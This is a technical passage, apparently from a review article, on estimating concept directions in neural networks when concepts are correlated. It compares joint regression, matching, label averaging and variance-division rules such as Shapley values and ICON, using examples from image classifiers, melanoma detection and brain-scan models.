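If an analyst has labelled every probe example for every concept, they know how often the concepts occur together and can use this to tell apart the two example networks with identical difference-of-means vectors. Conditioning means estimating one concept's direction while holding the others fixed, either with a regression on all the labels at once or by comparing examples that agree on the other concepts.

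### Regression on all the labels

The difference of means is what a regression of the activations on a single label returns. Joint regression includes the labels of the other concepts too. For two concepts, it finds the vectors b₀, b₁ and b₂ that minimise the sum, over all examples, of

‖a − b₀ − b₁t₁ − b₂t₂‖²

Under the linear model, b₁ and b₂ converge to the encoding directions p₁ and p₂ as the examples accumulate. To see why, take the covariance of the activations with each label. The noise drops out because it is independent of the labels, which leaves

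Cov(a, t₁) = Var(t₁) p₁ + Cov(t₁, t₂) p₂

Cov(a, t₂) = Cov(t₁, t₂) p₁ + Var(t₂) p₂

The analyst can measure everything in the two equations except p₁ and p₂, so the equations can be solved for both vectors. With K concepts there are K such equations, and they have a unique solution unless some label is an exact linear function of the others. The derivation doesn't depend on the angle between p₁ and p₂, so it holds whether or not the network encodes the concepts orthogonally.

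If each concept is present in half of the examples, eliminating p₂ gives

p₁ = (v₁ − ρv₂) / (1 − ρ²)

In the running example, v₁ = (1, 0.5), v₂ = (0.5, 1) and ρ = 0.5. Subtracting half of v₂ from v₁ leaves (0.75, 0), and dividing by 0.75 gives (1, 0), the true direction. Gram–Schmidt also subtracts a multiple of v₂, but it subtracts 0.8 of it, because it takes the coefficient from the overlap of the vectors. Joint regression takes its coefficient from the co-occurrence of the labels, so it treats the two networks differently:

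| | Correlated labels, orthogonal encoding | Uncorrelated labels, overlapping encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of v₂ subtracted by Gram–Schmidt | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Multiple of v₂ subtracted by joint regression | 0.5 | 0 |
| Direction found by joint regression | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Sensitivity along that direction | 0 | 0.5 |
| True sensitivity | 0 | 0.5 |

Joint regression also works when the concepts have unequal frequencies. When concept 2 was present in only 10 percent of the examples, the symmetric repair overcorrected concept 1. Joint regression instead subtracts 0.12v₂ from v₁ = (1, 0.12), which leaves (0.96, 0) before rescaling. Rescaling a neuron leaves the sensitivities unchanged, as it does with the difference of means.

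The calculation is equivalent to reweighting the examples. When ρ = 0.5, images with both concepts are three times as common as images with concept 1 alone, so the regression gives each image with both concepts a third as much weight. It balances the images without concept 1 in the same way. Concept 2 is then equally common in the images with and without concept 1, so its direction cancels when the regression compares them.

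### Matched examples

Matching creates this balance by selecting examples. The analyst sorts the probe dataset into groups whose examples have the same value of concept 2. Within each group, the analyst subtracts the average activation of examples without concept 1 from the average activation of examples with it, then averages these differences across groups. In the network with correlated labels and no noise, images with both concepts lie at (1, 1) and images with only concept 2 lie at (0, 1), so their difference is (1, 0). Images without concept 2 give the same difference.

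In the E2 version of Elements, comparing red triangles only with green or blue triangles would have kept "triangle" out of the "red" vector.

The comparison also works on the network's outputs, without a concept vector. In the bar images of Goyal and colleagues, an analyst could compare the network's average output on red and green horizontal bars, then do the same for vertical bars. If colour depended only on orientation, this would estimate the causal concept effect without a generative model. But when 99 percent of horizontal bars and 1 percent of vertical bars were red, only one bar in a hundred would have the less common colour for its orientation.

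*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested how an unbalanced set of examples affects steering, which means adding a vector to a language model's activations so that its text expresses a concept. The experiment used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and compared two sets of examples of the same size. One set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90 percent of the other came from a single cluster of topics. The steering score of vectors computed from averages fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed one, and the skewed vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Subtracting their component along that direction, which was obtained from topic labels, raised the score to 0.583. This subtraction is a Gram–Schmidt step, and it evidently worked because the topic vector, which the step leaves unchanged,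 was accurate enough.

Class is an obvious variable to match on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* advises taking all the examples used to compute a shortcut's vector from one class. A shortcut is correlated with the class, and therefore with every concept that distinguishes the class. Within one class, those concepts should be about equally common in examples with and without the shortcut, if both groups represent the class well.

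In the timestamp experiment of Erogullari and colleagues, using only pictures of blond people would have removed blond hair from the timestamp vector but not the white box, because the box's frequency depended on the timestamp and not on hair colour.

Selecting one class can also create a correlation. Suppose red and triangle are independent, each present in half of the images, and a class consists of all images with at least one of them. Within the class, half of the red images contain a triangle, but every image without red contains one. The one-class vector for red is then the red direction minus half the triangle direction. The advice suits artefacts such as timestamps, which do not help to define the class.

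### Class averages as labels

An earlier method does the opposite and keeps only the differences between classes. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, were concerned with hidden factors that influence both the image and the concept labels. Strong reflections, for instance, can change a photograph and also mislead the person who labels the bird's colour. They model the recorded label c of a concept as

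c = f(y) + h(u) + noise

where y is the class and u is the hidden factor. If u and the noise are independent of the class, then averaging c over all examples of a class leaves f(y) plus a constant. The class serves as what economists call an instrumental variable, something correlated with the quantity of interest but not with the hidden factor.

The procedure replaces each image's concept labels with the average labels of its class, trains a network to predict these averages from the image, and then predicts the class from the predicted concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman suggest using the averaged labels for TCAV too, but they tested only networks that classify images from predicted concepts.

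The test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 312 attributes. One annotator had marked a pelagic cormorant's back and upper tail as definitely green, apparently because of the colour of the surroundings. The species averages for these attributes were 0.12 and 0.07, and the network trained on averages predicted 0.11 and 0.16. The correct species was among the network's top five guesses for 49.3 percent of pictures, up from 39.5 percent. In simulations, more data did not remove the ordinary procedure's error, while averaging the labels brought the estimates closer to the true concepts. Recovery was perfect only when the hidden factor acted in directions orthogonal to the class directions.

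This removes errors that vary within a class, which is useful when annotators are unreliable, but it does little about concepts that occur together. If red plumage and a crest belong to the same species, they are at least as strongly correlated in the species averages as in the individual birds. Even without this correlation, a joint regression on the averages could not separate all 312 attributes, because 200 species provide at most 199 independent differences. A shortcut also breaks the method's main assumption, because the shortcut's frequency depends on the class. Bahadori and Heckerman say that Goyal and colleagues address correlations among concepts, while their own work addresses noise and spurious links between images and concept labels.

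### Negative examples in a melanoma classifier

Matching depends as much on the examples without the concept as on those with it. Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and built vectors for features dermatologists look for, such as streaks and vascular structures. The probe images came from a dataset in which experts labelled each feature as regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical), or absent. They used 70 images per concept and trained 30 vectors for each.

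With random images as negatives, the classifiers used to derive the vectors were only 50 to 65 percent accurate, where guessing would give about 50. With images labelled "absent" as negatives, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent but, oddly, opposite concepts tended to have the most similar vectors. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that opposites had similar vectors because they had the same negatives.

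The linear model supports this explanation. Suppose that any vascular structure shifts the activations by (1, 0), that regularity adds (0, 0.5) and that irregularity adds (0, −0.5). Relative to images without such structures, the vector for regular structures is (1, 0.5) and the vector for irregular ones is (1, −0.5), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Each vector correctly represents the change from "absent", but most of that change is the shared presence of a structure. Subtracting irregular examples from regular ones holds presence fixed and gives (0, 1), which is regularity alone. Kim and colleagues make this kind of comparison with their relative vector.

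Sampling noise also raises the similarity between concept vectors. If two difference-of-means vectors use the same negatives and equal numbers of positives, their expected similarity is about 0.5 even when the network encodes neither concept, because the shared negatives add the same random error to both. Nicolson and colleagues used classifier weights, so this figure is only a rough guide, but at such low accuracies noise probably made up much of each vector.

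The TCAV scores showed no sign of a problem. They were similar with either set of negatives and consistent across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set of vectors for the medical concepts could produce meaningful scores.

Some current methods use other concepts as negatives by design. *ConEx* (2026), which draws heatmaps for concepts, takes the average for image regions showing a concept and subtracts the average for regions showing other concepts. If each region shows a single concept, the resulting vector is the concept's own direction minus an average of all the others. The "red" vector in Elements has the same problem.

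### The price in examples

Conditioning relies on examples in which one concept occurs without the other, and strong correlation makes these rare. The variance inflation factor measures the cost. For two concepts it is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Correlation between the labels multiplies the variance of the estimated direction by this factor, so the analyst needs that many times as many examples for the same precision. With more than two concepts, ρ² is the share of a label's variance that the other labels together predict.

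The next table covers the case where each concept is present in half of the examples. The last two columns give how much p₂ the estimate for concept 1 contains per unit of p₁.

| Label correlation | Variance inflation | Examples with only concept 1, per 1,000 | p₂ left by the difference of means | p₂ left by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 125 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
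| 0.99 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 1 | No unique answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Conditioning can still be practical when real attributes are strongly correlated. *MANCE* (2026) reports a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.78 between "male" and "wearing lipstick" in CelebA, which gives an inflation factor of 2.6 for that pair alone. CelebA is large enough to tolerate that, but a typical TCAV probe dataset can't tolerate much more. With 30 images that have a concept and 30 that do not, a correlation of 0.9 leaves only one or two images with concept 1 alone.

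Conditioning removes a systematic error but increases the random error. In the linear model, let τ be the standard deviation of the output due to unlabelled factors. For strongly correlated concepts, the joint regression has a smaller mean squared error than regressing on one concept alone once the number of examples with exactly one of the two concepts exceeds roughly (τ/s₂)². If τ is three times the effect of concept 2, this threshold is only about nine examples, though a precise estimate needs more.

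Ridge regression reduces the random error by adding a small number α to the variance of each label before solving the equations. The table uses α = 0.01, the value in *ConceptBasis*. The penalty also leaves some of concept 2 in the estimate for concept 1. This amount grows with the correlation and is larger for rare concepts, because their labels have little variance. If both concepts are present in 9 percent of the images and have a correlation of 0.9, the ridge estimate for concept 1 contains 0.35 of p₂.

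At a correlation of 1, the data determine only the sum p₁ + p₂. Ridge regression assigns half of the sum to each concept, but that split comes from the penalty. Dividing the effect between the concepts therefore requires an explicit rule, such as the one Rane and colleagues apply to shared variance. The alternative is to obtain new images. According to the reproducibility study, a correction method that generates its own altered images can work even at a correlation of 1, whereas methods based on concept vectors need at least one class with examples both with and without the shortcut. However, the image generator may have learned the same correlation, a risk that Goyal and colleagues described.

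Concepts that exclude each other can cause the same breakdown. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe aircraft manoeuvres using the labels "lead pursuit" and "lag pursuit", exactly one of which applies at any time. Their correlation is −1, so a regression on both has no unique solution. The usual remedy is to omit one label and read the other's coefficient as the change from one manoeuvre to the other. With red, green and blue, omitting blue gives the contrasts r − b and g − b. Keeping all three and adding a very small ridge penalty gives r − (r + g + b)/3 for red, which is again the vector that also means "not blue".

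### Missing and mistaken labels

Joint regression needs a label for every concept on every example, not just for the concepts someone happened to notice. In *ConceptBasis*, a vision-language model first listed the properties it saw in each training image, naming 8.2 on average. When it had to answer yes or no for each of 256 properties, it found an average of 22.5. This took about 4.7 million answers for the 18,211 training images. A regression on the original lists would have treated all the unmentioned properties as absent.

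Random labelling errors weaken the correction considerably. Suppose ρ = 0.5, each concept is present in half of the examples, and 10 percent of the labels for concept 2 are wrong. Conditioning on these labels leaves 0.21 of p₂ in the vector for concept 1, compared with 0.5 without conditioning. At ρ = 0.9, it leaves 0.67.

An unlabelled concept still contributes to the estimate, and conditioning on other concepts can increase its contribution. Suppose concept 1 has a correlation of 0.6 with concept 2 and 0.3 with an unlabelled concept 3, and concepts 2 and 3 are uncorrelated. The difference of means for concept 1 contains 0.6 of p₂ and 0.3 of p₃. Conditioning on concept 2 removes all of p₂ but raises the share of p₃ to 0.47, because it removes variation in concept 1 that is unrelated to concept 3. If concept 3 affects the output and concept 2 does not, conditioning increases the error.

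Causal inference needs an assumption, called ignorability, that rules out such hidden causes. Rountree and colleagues make it explicitly and also assume that their list of concepts covers the main factors behind the output. They build a network whose output depends on the input only through its concept vectors, so part of the assumption holds by design, which isn't guaranteed for an ordinary classifier.

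*ConceptBasis* acknowledges that its estimates control only for concepts in its dictionary. Its labelling rules leave a rather large gap, because the labelling model judged only the main object in each picture and ignored the background, other objects and lighting, while the network encodes the whole picture. The regression therefore does not control for the sky behind an airplane, for example.

### Effects that do not simply add up

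The linear model assumes that a concept shifts the activations by the same amount whatever else is in the image. Suppose instead that the two concepts together add a further vector q:

a = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + q t₁t₂ + noise

Concept 1 then shifts the activations by p₁ when concept 2 is absent and by p₁ + q when it is present. Joint regression without the extra term gives a weighted average of the two shifts, which is p₁ + q/2 in the running example. Matching estimates the two shifts separately. If every image of a class contains concept 2, as every picture of a striped triangle contains a triangle, p₁ + q is the right direction for that class.

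An analyst can add the products of labels to the regression, but the 256 concepts of *ConceptBasis* form 32,640 pairs, which is more than the number of training images. Rountree and colleagues instead measure the effect of each concept separately for each combination of labels, and keep an interaction term for the part of the total effect that the separate contributions do not explain.

Some concepts may have no constant direction. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, examined a generative model of molecules written as strings of symbols. Chemical properties were correlated with superficial features of the strings, such as their length. The researchers regressed each property on four such features and checked whether the model's internal code still predicted the remainder. This is a form of conditioning, though they used it only to select properties worth testing.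 They then moved the codes along the directions for those properties, decoded them into molecules and computed the molecules' properties. Six properties, including molecular size and solubility in fats, changed steadily in the intended direction. For some others, the best direction depended on the starting molecule, so no single vector could describe them, however well the analyst controlled for correlated features.

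When one concept causes another, controlling for the second leaves only the direct effect of the first. In the earlier example of smiles and teeth, this is 1 rather than 2.2. Controlling for a concept can also introduce an error if some relevant concepts have no labels. Suppose talking also bares the teeth but has no label. Among faces with visible teeth, those that are not smiling are more likely to be talking, so controlling for teeth makes the vector for smiling partly mean "not talking".

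### Conditioning first, then orthogonality

*ConceptBasis* combines the two kinds of repair. It estimates the directions of 256 visual properties by joint ridge regression, then trains the representation to make those directions nearly orthogonal. The images come from THINGS, a dataset of everyday objects, with 1,298 kinds of object for training and 278 others for testing. A large network that places images and captions in a common space stays fixed. Two small networks called adapters, one for images and one for captions, convert its output into 256 numbers. The adapters are trained to match images with their captions, and once per pass through the data an extra update to them reduces the overlap between concept directions.

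Overlap here is the root mean square of the cosine similarities between different concepts. A retrieval test adds up an image's scores along the directions for ten properties, and counts how often the right image is among the top five of 278. The table compares three ways of training the adapters and several ways of computing the vectors afterwards:

| Training of the adapters | Vectors used in the test | Overlap | Retrieval |
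|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | Difference of means | 0.171 | 0.572 |
| Captions only | Joint regression | 0.111 | 0.575 |
| Captions only | Joint regression, then symmetric orthogonalisation | 0 | 0.657 |
| Captions, and orthogonal difference-of-means vectors | Difference of means | 0.124 | 0.620 |
| Captions, and orthogonal difference-of-means vectors | Joint regression | 0.109 | 0.518 |
| Captions, and orthogonal joint-regression vectors | Joint regression | 0.057 | 0.728 |

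The first two rows use the same adapters, so they differ only in conditioning. Joint regression reduced the overlap by about a third, so a good part of it came from correlated labels. The remaining 0.111 is well above the 0.063 expected for random directions in 256 dimensions. Some of it may come from the ridge penalty or unlabelled concepts, and some is probably real overlap in how the network encodes the properties.

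Training the difference-of-means vectors to be orthogonal can go wrong, as the fifth row shows. In the linear model with ρ = 0.5, those vectors are orthogonal only if the encoding directions have a cosine similarity of −0.8. Training on the wrong vectors therefore pushes the network to encode correlated concepts in opposing directions. This is consistent with the drop in retrieval from 0.575 to 0.518 when the test used joint-regression vectors.

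A high retrieval score does not show that the directions are accurate, however. Vectors can score well by responding to one property and ignoring the rest, even if they do not point along the encoding directions. Symmetric orthogonalisation improved retrieval without changing the network, and adapters trained directly on the retrieval task scored 0.822 with an overlap of 0.104, almost twice that of *ConceptBasis*. Unlike retrieval, detection was less accurate with *ConceptBasis* than with the difference of means. The average AUROC on 174 of the properties was 0.868 for *ConceptBasis* and 0.907 for the difference of means, as one would expect if conditioning had removed evidence borrowed from correlated properties.

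Only the method in the second row repairs the explanation of an existing network. It was not compared with paired images, so the experiment does not show how close the joint-regression vectors came to the true directions. The last row is for an adapted network, which matches images with captions about as well as before (0.967 against 0.968 for training on captions alone) but encodes the properties differently. Its directions describe that network, so an analyst could not use them to explain the original one.

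## How should the part that correlated concepts share be divided?

Joint regression can separate the effects of two concepts as long as each sometimes occurs without the other. Many importance scores instead measure how much of a layer's variance each concept explains. When concepts are correlated, either one can explain some of the same variance, and more data will not determine which one to credit for it.

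One neuron is enough to show this. Take two concepts, c₁ and c₂, both scaled to have a variance of 1, with a label correlation of 0.5. The neuron's activation is

a = c₁ + 2c₂ + noise

with a noise variance of 3. The variance of the activation is 1 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 10. The 1 and the 4 come from the two concepts separately, the 2 from their tendency to vary together, and the 3 from the noise.

A regression on both concepts explains 7 of these 10 units. Concept 1 explains 4 units on its own, but adds only 0.75 if concept 2 is already in the regression. Concept 2 explains 6.25 on its own and adds 3 after concept 1. The remaining 3.25 units go to whichever concept enters first.

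Joint regression recovers both coefficients, 1 and 2. Only the division of the variance is arbitrary, so any score based on variance shares needs a rule for dividing the variance.

### Five rules and one neuron

*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) pictures the explained variance as two overlapping circles. A rule can count the overlap for both concepts, leave it out or split it. Counting it for both gives the marginal R², the share of variance that each concept explains alone. Leaving it out gives the partial R², the share that each concept adds after all the others. With coefficients β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ, concept 1 explains (β₁ + ρβ₂)² alone and adds β₁²(1 − ρ²) after concept 2.

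The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages a concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could enter the regression. With two concepts, each gets half of the overlap. The number of regressions doubles with each added concept, because the calculation uses every subset of concepts. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, count 1,024 regressions for ten variables. For 31 variables there would be about two billion.

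Sequential sums of squares enter concepts in a single order and credit each with what it adds when it enters. If the stronger concept enters first, it gets the whole overlap. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, examines proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), which averages these credits over different orders and gives more weight to orders in which concepts that add little come last.

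The table gives each rule's shares as percentages of the neuron's variance. The last column is for a different neuron that has the same total variance and the same response to concept 2, but does not respond to concept 1.

| Rule | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Sum | Concept 1 when ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count for each (marginal R²) | 40 | 62.5 | 102.5 | 10 |
| Count for neither (partial R²) | 7.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 0 |
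| Split evenly (Shapley) | 23.75 | 46.25 | 70 | 5 |
| Give to the stronger (sequential) | 7.5 | 62.5 | 70 | 0 |
| Weighted average (PMVD) | 14 | 56 | 70 | 0 |

If an experimenter could set each concept independently, concept 1 would produce 1 unit of variance and concept 2 would produce 4. With two concepts, partial R² and PMVD preserve this 1:4 ratio. The Shapley value makes the two contributions look more equal than they are, and the sequential rule makes them look less equal.

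The picture of overlapping circles fails when the correlation works against the effects. If the correlation in the example is −0.5, concept 1 explains nothing alone but adds 0.75 after concept 2. The "overlap" is then negative, and marginal R² is zero for a concept that the neuron depends on.

The rules differ most clearly when concepts are perfectly correlated. Suppose a neuron responds to one concept with coefficient β, and the analyst's list contains *d* labels that always agree. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) shows that the Shapley value gives each label β²/*d*, which is close to zero when *d* is large. Marginal R² gives each label β², and partial R² gives each zero. The sequential rule gives β² to one arbitrarily chosen label.

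The Shapley value violates a requirement that Grömping calls "exclusion", which says that a concept with a coefficient of zero must get a share of zero. Exclusion is the right requirement for direct effects, but Grömping argues that violating it is sometimes reasonable, because a variable can act entirely through other variables. In the earlier example of smiles and teeth, a network that responded only to teeth would have no direct sensitivity to smiling, but adding a smile would still change its output on average.

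*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) also argues that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone choosing which measurements to collect can treat shared information as redundant and use a conditional measure. But if the aim is to find which measurements carry a predictive signal, it may make sense to credit several measurements for the same signal. The paper's method replaces the correlated variables with uncorrelated ones, scores those, and then distributes the scores among the original variables.

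In the linear case with normally distributed variables, symmetric orthogonalisation produces the stand-ins when applied to the variables instead of to concept vectors. For the neuron above, passing the scores back gives 23.75 and 46.25 percent, which are the Shapley shares. Dividing the shared part still requires a rule, and orthogonalisation supplies one, which for two concepts is an even split.

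### How ICON divides a layer

ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, assigns shared variance to the stronger concept. It requires an auditing dataset, whose examples are labelled for every concept and for the outcome that the network predicts. ICON treats the outcome as another concept. Before the calculation, it scales every concept and every neuron to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so rescaling a neuron's activations does not change the result.

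The first stage is partial least squares, a method for finding what two sets of variables have in common. It looks for one weighted sum of the neurons and one weighted sum of the concepts whose covariance is as large as possible:

maximise Cov(Hu, Cv), where u and v have length one

H contains the activations, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, and C contains the labels in the same form. ICON then subtracts the part of the activations that the sum Hu accounts for and the part of the labels that Cv accounts for, and repeats the search on the remainders. It stops when a new pair explains less than 1 percent of the total squared covariance between labels and activations.

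The resulting combinations of concepts are uncorrelated across the examples, and in that sense mutually orthogonal. Rane and colleagues call them "independent canonical concepts", which gives ICON its name. A combination might be 0.8 times "male" plus 0.5 times "tall" plus small amounts of the other concepts, and "male" can appear in several combinations. ICON does not force the vectors for "male" and "tall" to be at right angles, so it does not require the network to encode them that way.

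The second stage converts the combinations back into named concepts. Because the activation sums Hu are also uncorrelated, their contributions to the layer's variance add up without overlap. For each activation sum, ICON ranks the concepts by their squared weights in v. It then enters them into a regression in that order and credits each with the additional variance it explains. A concept's importance is the sum of its credits, as a share of the layer's variance. Unexplained variance gets its own share, so the shares sum to one.

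For the single neuron above, partial least squares finds one combination, with weights of 0.62 for concept 1 and 0.78 for concept 2. Concept 2 has the larger weight, so it enters first and gets 62.5 percent. Concept 1 gets 7.5 percent, and 30 percent remains unexplained.

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot determine how to divide the shared variance. They call their rule a convention, chosen to reduce false positives when screening networks for shortcuts. They cite Grömping's 2015 review, *Variable importance in regression models*, in support, but she rejects sequential shares except in rare cases where the variables have a natural order, and finds no convincing theoretical basis for any of the available measures. In her 2007 paper, she warns that an order chosen automatically from the data can produce "quite arbitrary allocations".

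### A simulation with 85 irrelevant concepts

To test ICON against known answers, Rane and colleagues used ToyBrains, a program that draws simple images from sixteen adjustable attributes. They defined 100 concepts. Fifteen influenced the image, and two of those also influenced the outcome label. The other 85 did not influence the image, so their true importance was zero, but 60 of them were correlated with one of the 15 at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

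They trained 90 networks, one for each combination of six versions of the causal relationships, five layer sizes and three random starts. Each method then received 500 images labelled for 30 of the concepts. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance produced by setting that concept to its different values. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated importance, after scaling both to sum to one. An error of 0.22 means that 22 percent of the importance was assigned to the wrong variables.

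| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second to last before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Last before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

Correlation caused much of the error in methods that score one concept at a time. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance given to irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 16 with marginal R² and 8 to 12 with linear probes, which score a concept by how accurately a classifier predicts it from the activations. With ICON, the importance given to irrelevant concepts hardly changed.

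Partial R² did not have this problem either. Its scores for irrelevant concepts did not rise with the correlation, but they were several times as high as ICON's even when the correlation was zero. These high scores look like sampling noise. In a regression on 500 examples, an irrelevant concept explains about 0.2 percent of the remaining variance by chance, and 25 such concepts together explain about 5 percent, which is a lot if the relevant concepts explain little. At the last layer before the output, partial R² needed about 5,000 examples to match the accuracy that ICON reached with about 250.

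ICON's advantage over partial R² therefore seems to come mostly from its stability with few examples, and less from its rule for dividing shared variance. Rane and colleagues attribute the near-tie at the output to its having only one dimension, which they say makes the regression well conditioned (numerically stable). But conditioning depends on the predictors, which here are the concepts, and these are the same at every layer. A more likely reason is that the concepts explain more of the output than of the hidden layers, so chance contributions matter less there.

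The simulation also avoids the hardest case for the sequential rule, in which two concepts that both influence the image share variance. The 15 concepts that influence the image vary independently of one another. Nearly all the difficult decisions are therefore between a concept that the image contains and an irrelevant one that occurs with it, and giving all the shared variance to the stronger concept is usually right.

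The comparison with concept vectors is less informative than the one with partial R². Rane and colleagues note that scores from probes and concept vectors are not shares of variance, so part of their error comes from the difference in scale. The seven methods also did not include orthogonalised concept vectors, PMVD or ridge regression, which might have reduced the noise in the joint regression with much less computation.

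### The frame that the network had never seen

In the skin-lesion experiment described earlier, both kinds of concept vector gave high importance to a microscope frame that the network had never seen. ICON gave the frame less than 1 percent in the last two layers for all nine auditing datasets, whereas the linear probe's score rose as the frame's correlation with melanoma increased, reaching 12 percent. ICON also gave the unseen timestamp less than 1 percent.

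A method could pass these tests by giving every artefact a score near zero, so Rane and colleagues also trained nine more networks to learn the shortcut, by putting frames on 10 to 90 percent of the melanoma pictures. At the output, the frame's share of the explained variance rose from about 0 for the original network to 43 percent for the network with the strongest shortcut. Frames contributed up to 7 percentage points to these networks' accuracy.

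Early layers encoded the frame in both kinds of network, as expected for something visible in the picture. Only the networks trained with the shortcut still encoded it near the output.

Rane and colleagues did not test ICON on a network that uses the frame when the frame is strongly correlated with melanoma. They examined the shortcut networks on a dataset where this correlation was only 0.30, and used correlations up to 0.94 only for the network that ignored the frame. At 0.94, just 12 percent of the frame's variance is independent of the melanoma label, so if the label enters first, it gets most of the credit for a frame that the network does use. The experiments show that ICON rarely raises a false alarm when the correlation is high, but not that it would still detect a real shortcut.

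### Binge drinking and brain age

Rane and colleagues then applied ICON to two networks trained on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used 30 concepts, such as sex, income, blood pressure and scanner position. Nobody knows the true importance of these concepts, so the researchers needed other ways to check ICON's results.

One network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. ICON attributed about 40 percent of the output's variance to sex and, after accounting for sex, almost none to binge drinking. The linear probe also ranked sex highly but gave importance to several health-related concepts too.

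To check this, the researchers trained a new network on data in which equal proportions of men and women were binge drinkers. Its accuracy was 53.3 percent, so it lost about two thirds of the original network's advantage over guessing. In the original data, sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23. With groups of roughly equal size, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than the original network. Retraining produces a different network, so it cannot prove what the original one used, but together these figures strongly suggest that the original relied mainly on sex.

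The other network predicted a person's age from a scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77 percent of the output's variance to age and less than 1 percent to the other concepts together, leaving about 22 percent unexplained. When a layer outputs only one number, ICON credits the first concept entered with the square of its correlation with that number, so the 77 percent mainly reflects how accurate the predictions are. It reveals little about how the network works, including the more important question of whether it estimates age through some other concept.

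Rane and colleagues tested eight concepts, including the five that each method ranked highest after age. For six of them, they could assemble a group of people in whom the concept was uncorrelated with age. A network that used blood pressure as a substitute for age, for example, should make larger errors on such a group. The average error changed by at most 0.069 years compared with a matched group, and no change was statistically significant. They could not assemble groups for the date of the scan, which ICON ranked highest, or employment status, which the probe ranked highest.

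### Testing for conditional independence

In their other check, Rane and colleagues tested whether the prediction still depends on a concept once age and the remaining concepts are known. They predicted the network's output from those other variables, did the same for the concept, and checked whether the two sets of errors were correlated. A correlation means that the concept carries information about the output that the other variables do not. Because they ran eight tests, they required a p-value below 0.00625.

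| Concept | ICON's share | Probe's score | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.004 | 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | < 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.44 |
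| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | 0.15 |

The three significant concepts are the three that ICON ranked highest. Rane and colleagues take this as a sign that even ICON's very small scores reflect real dependencies. The agreement is encouraging but limited evidence, since four of the shares round to the same 0.001 and blood pressure missed the threshold very narrowly. The test also measures nearly the same thing as ICON, what a concept adds beyond age and the other concepts, so one would expect them to agree more often than the test and the probe do. The probe scored employment status highest, probably only because retired people are older.

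Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, define importance by conditional independence. In their example, a network's output for "dog" may depend on "stick" when that concept is considered alone, but not once "tail" and "paws" are known. To test this, one can replace the concept's value with a random draw from its distribution given the other concepts. If the concept adds nothing, the altered data should be indistinguishable from the original.

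The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the concept adds nothing. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and the test rejects the claim if this grows to 1/α units, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. At a rate of 5 percent, the target is 20 units. Concepts with stronger evidence usually reach the target sooner, so they can be ranked by how quickly they reach it.

They also prove that a linear classifier's output can depend statistically on how strongly a concept is present even when the classifier's weights are orthogonal to the concept vector, because activations along the two directions may be correlated.

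Such a test needs no rule for dividing shared variance, because it measures only what a concept adds. As with partial R², if two labels always agree, each is redundant given the other, so the test finds neither important even if the network depends heavily on what they describe. Teneggi and Sulam also measure concepts by the dot product of the activations and a concept vector, so if a vector mixes two concepts, they would test the mixture. Rane and colleagues avoid this by using recorded labels.

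### What the sequential rule can hide

Giving shared variance to the stronger concept can leave a weaker one with almost no credit, even though the network uses it. If the correlation in the example neuron rises from 0.5 to 0.9, concept 1 gets only 2 percent of the explained variance, although its coefficient is still half as large as that of concept 2. If the two coefficients are almost equal at that higher correlation, the concept that enters first gets 95 percent and the other gets 5. A slightly different sample of examples can reverse the order and swap these shares.

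The rule can also favour a concept that the network does not use at all. Suppose that doctors call a lesion malignant if it has at least two of three signs. Each sign is present in half of the lesions, independently of the others, and the network's raw score simply counts the signs. The malignancy label has a correlation of 0.87 with the score, while each sign has a correlation of only 0.58. The label therefore enters first:

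| Variable | True share | ICON | Partial R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignancy label | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| First sign to enter | 33% | 3% | 17% |
| Second sign to enter | 33% | 6% | 17% |
| Third sign to enter | 33% | 17% | 17% |

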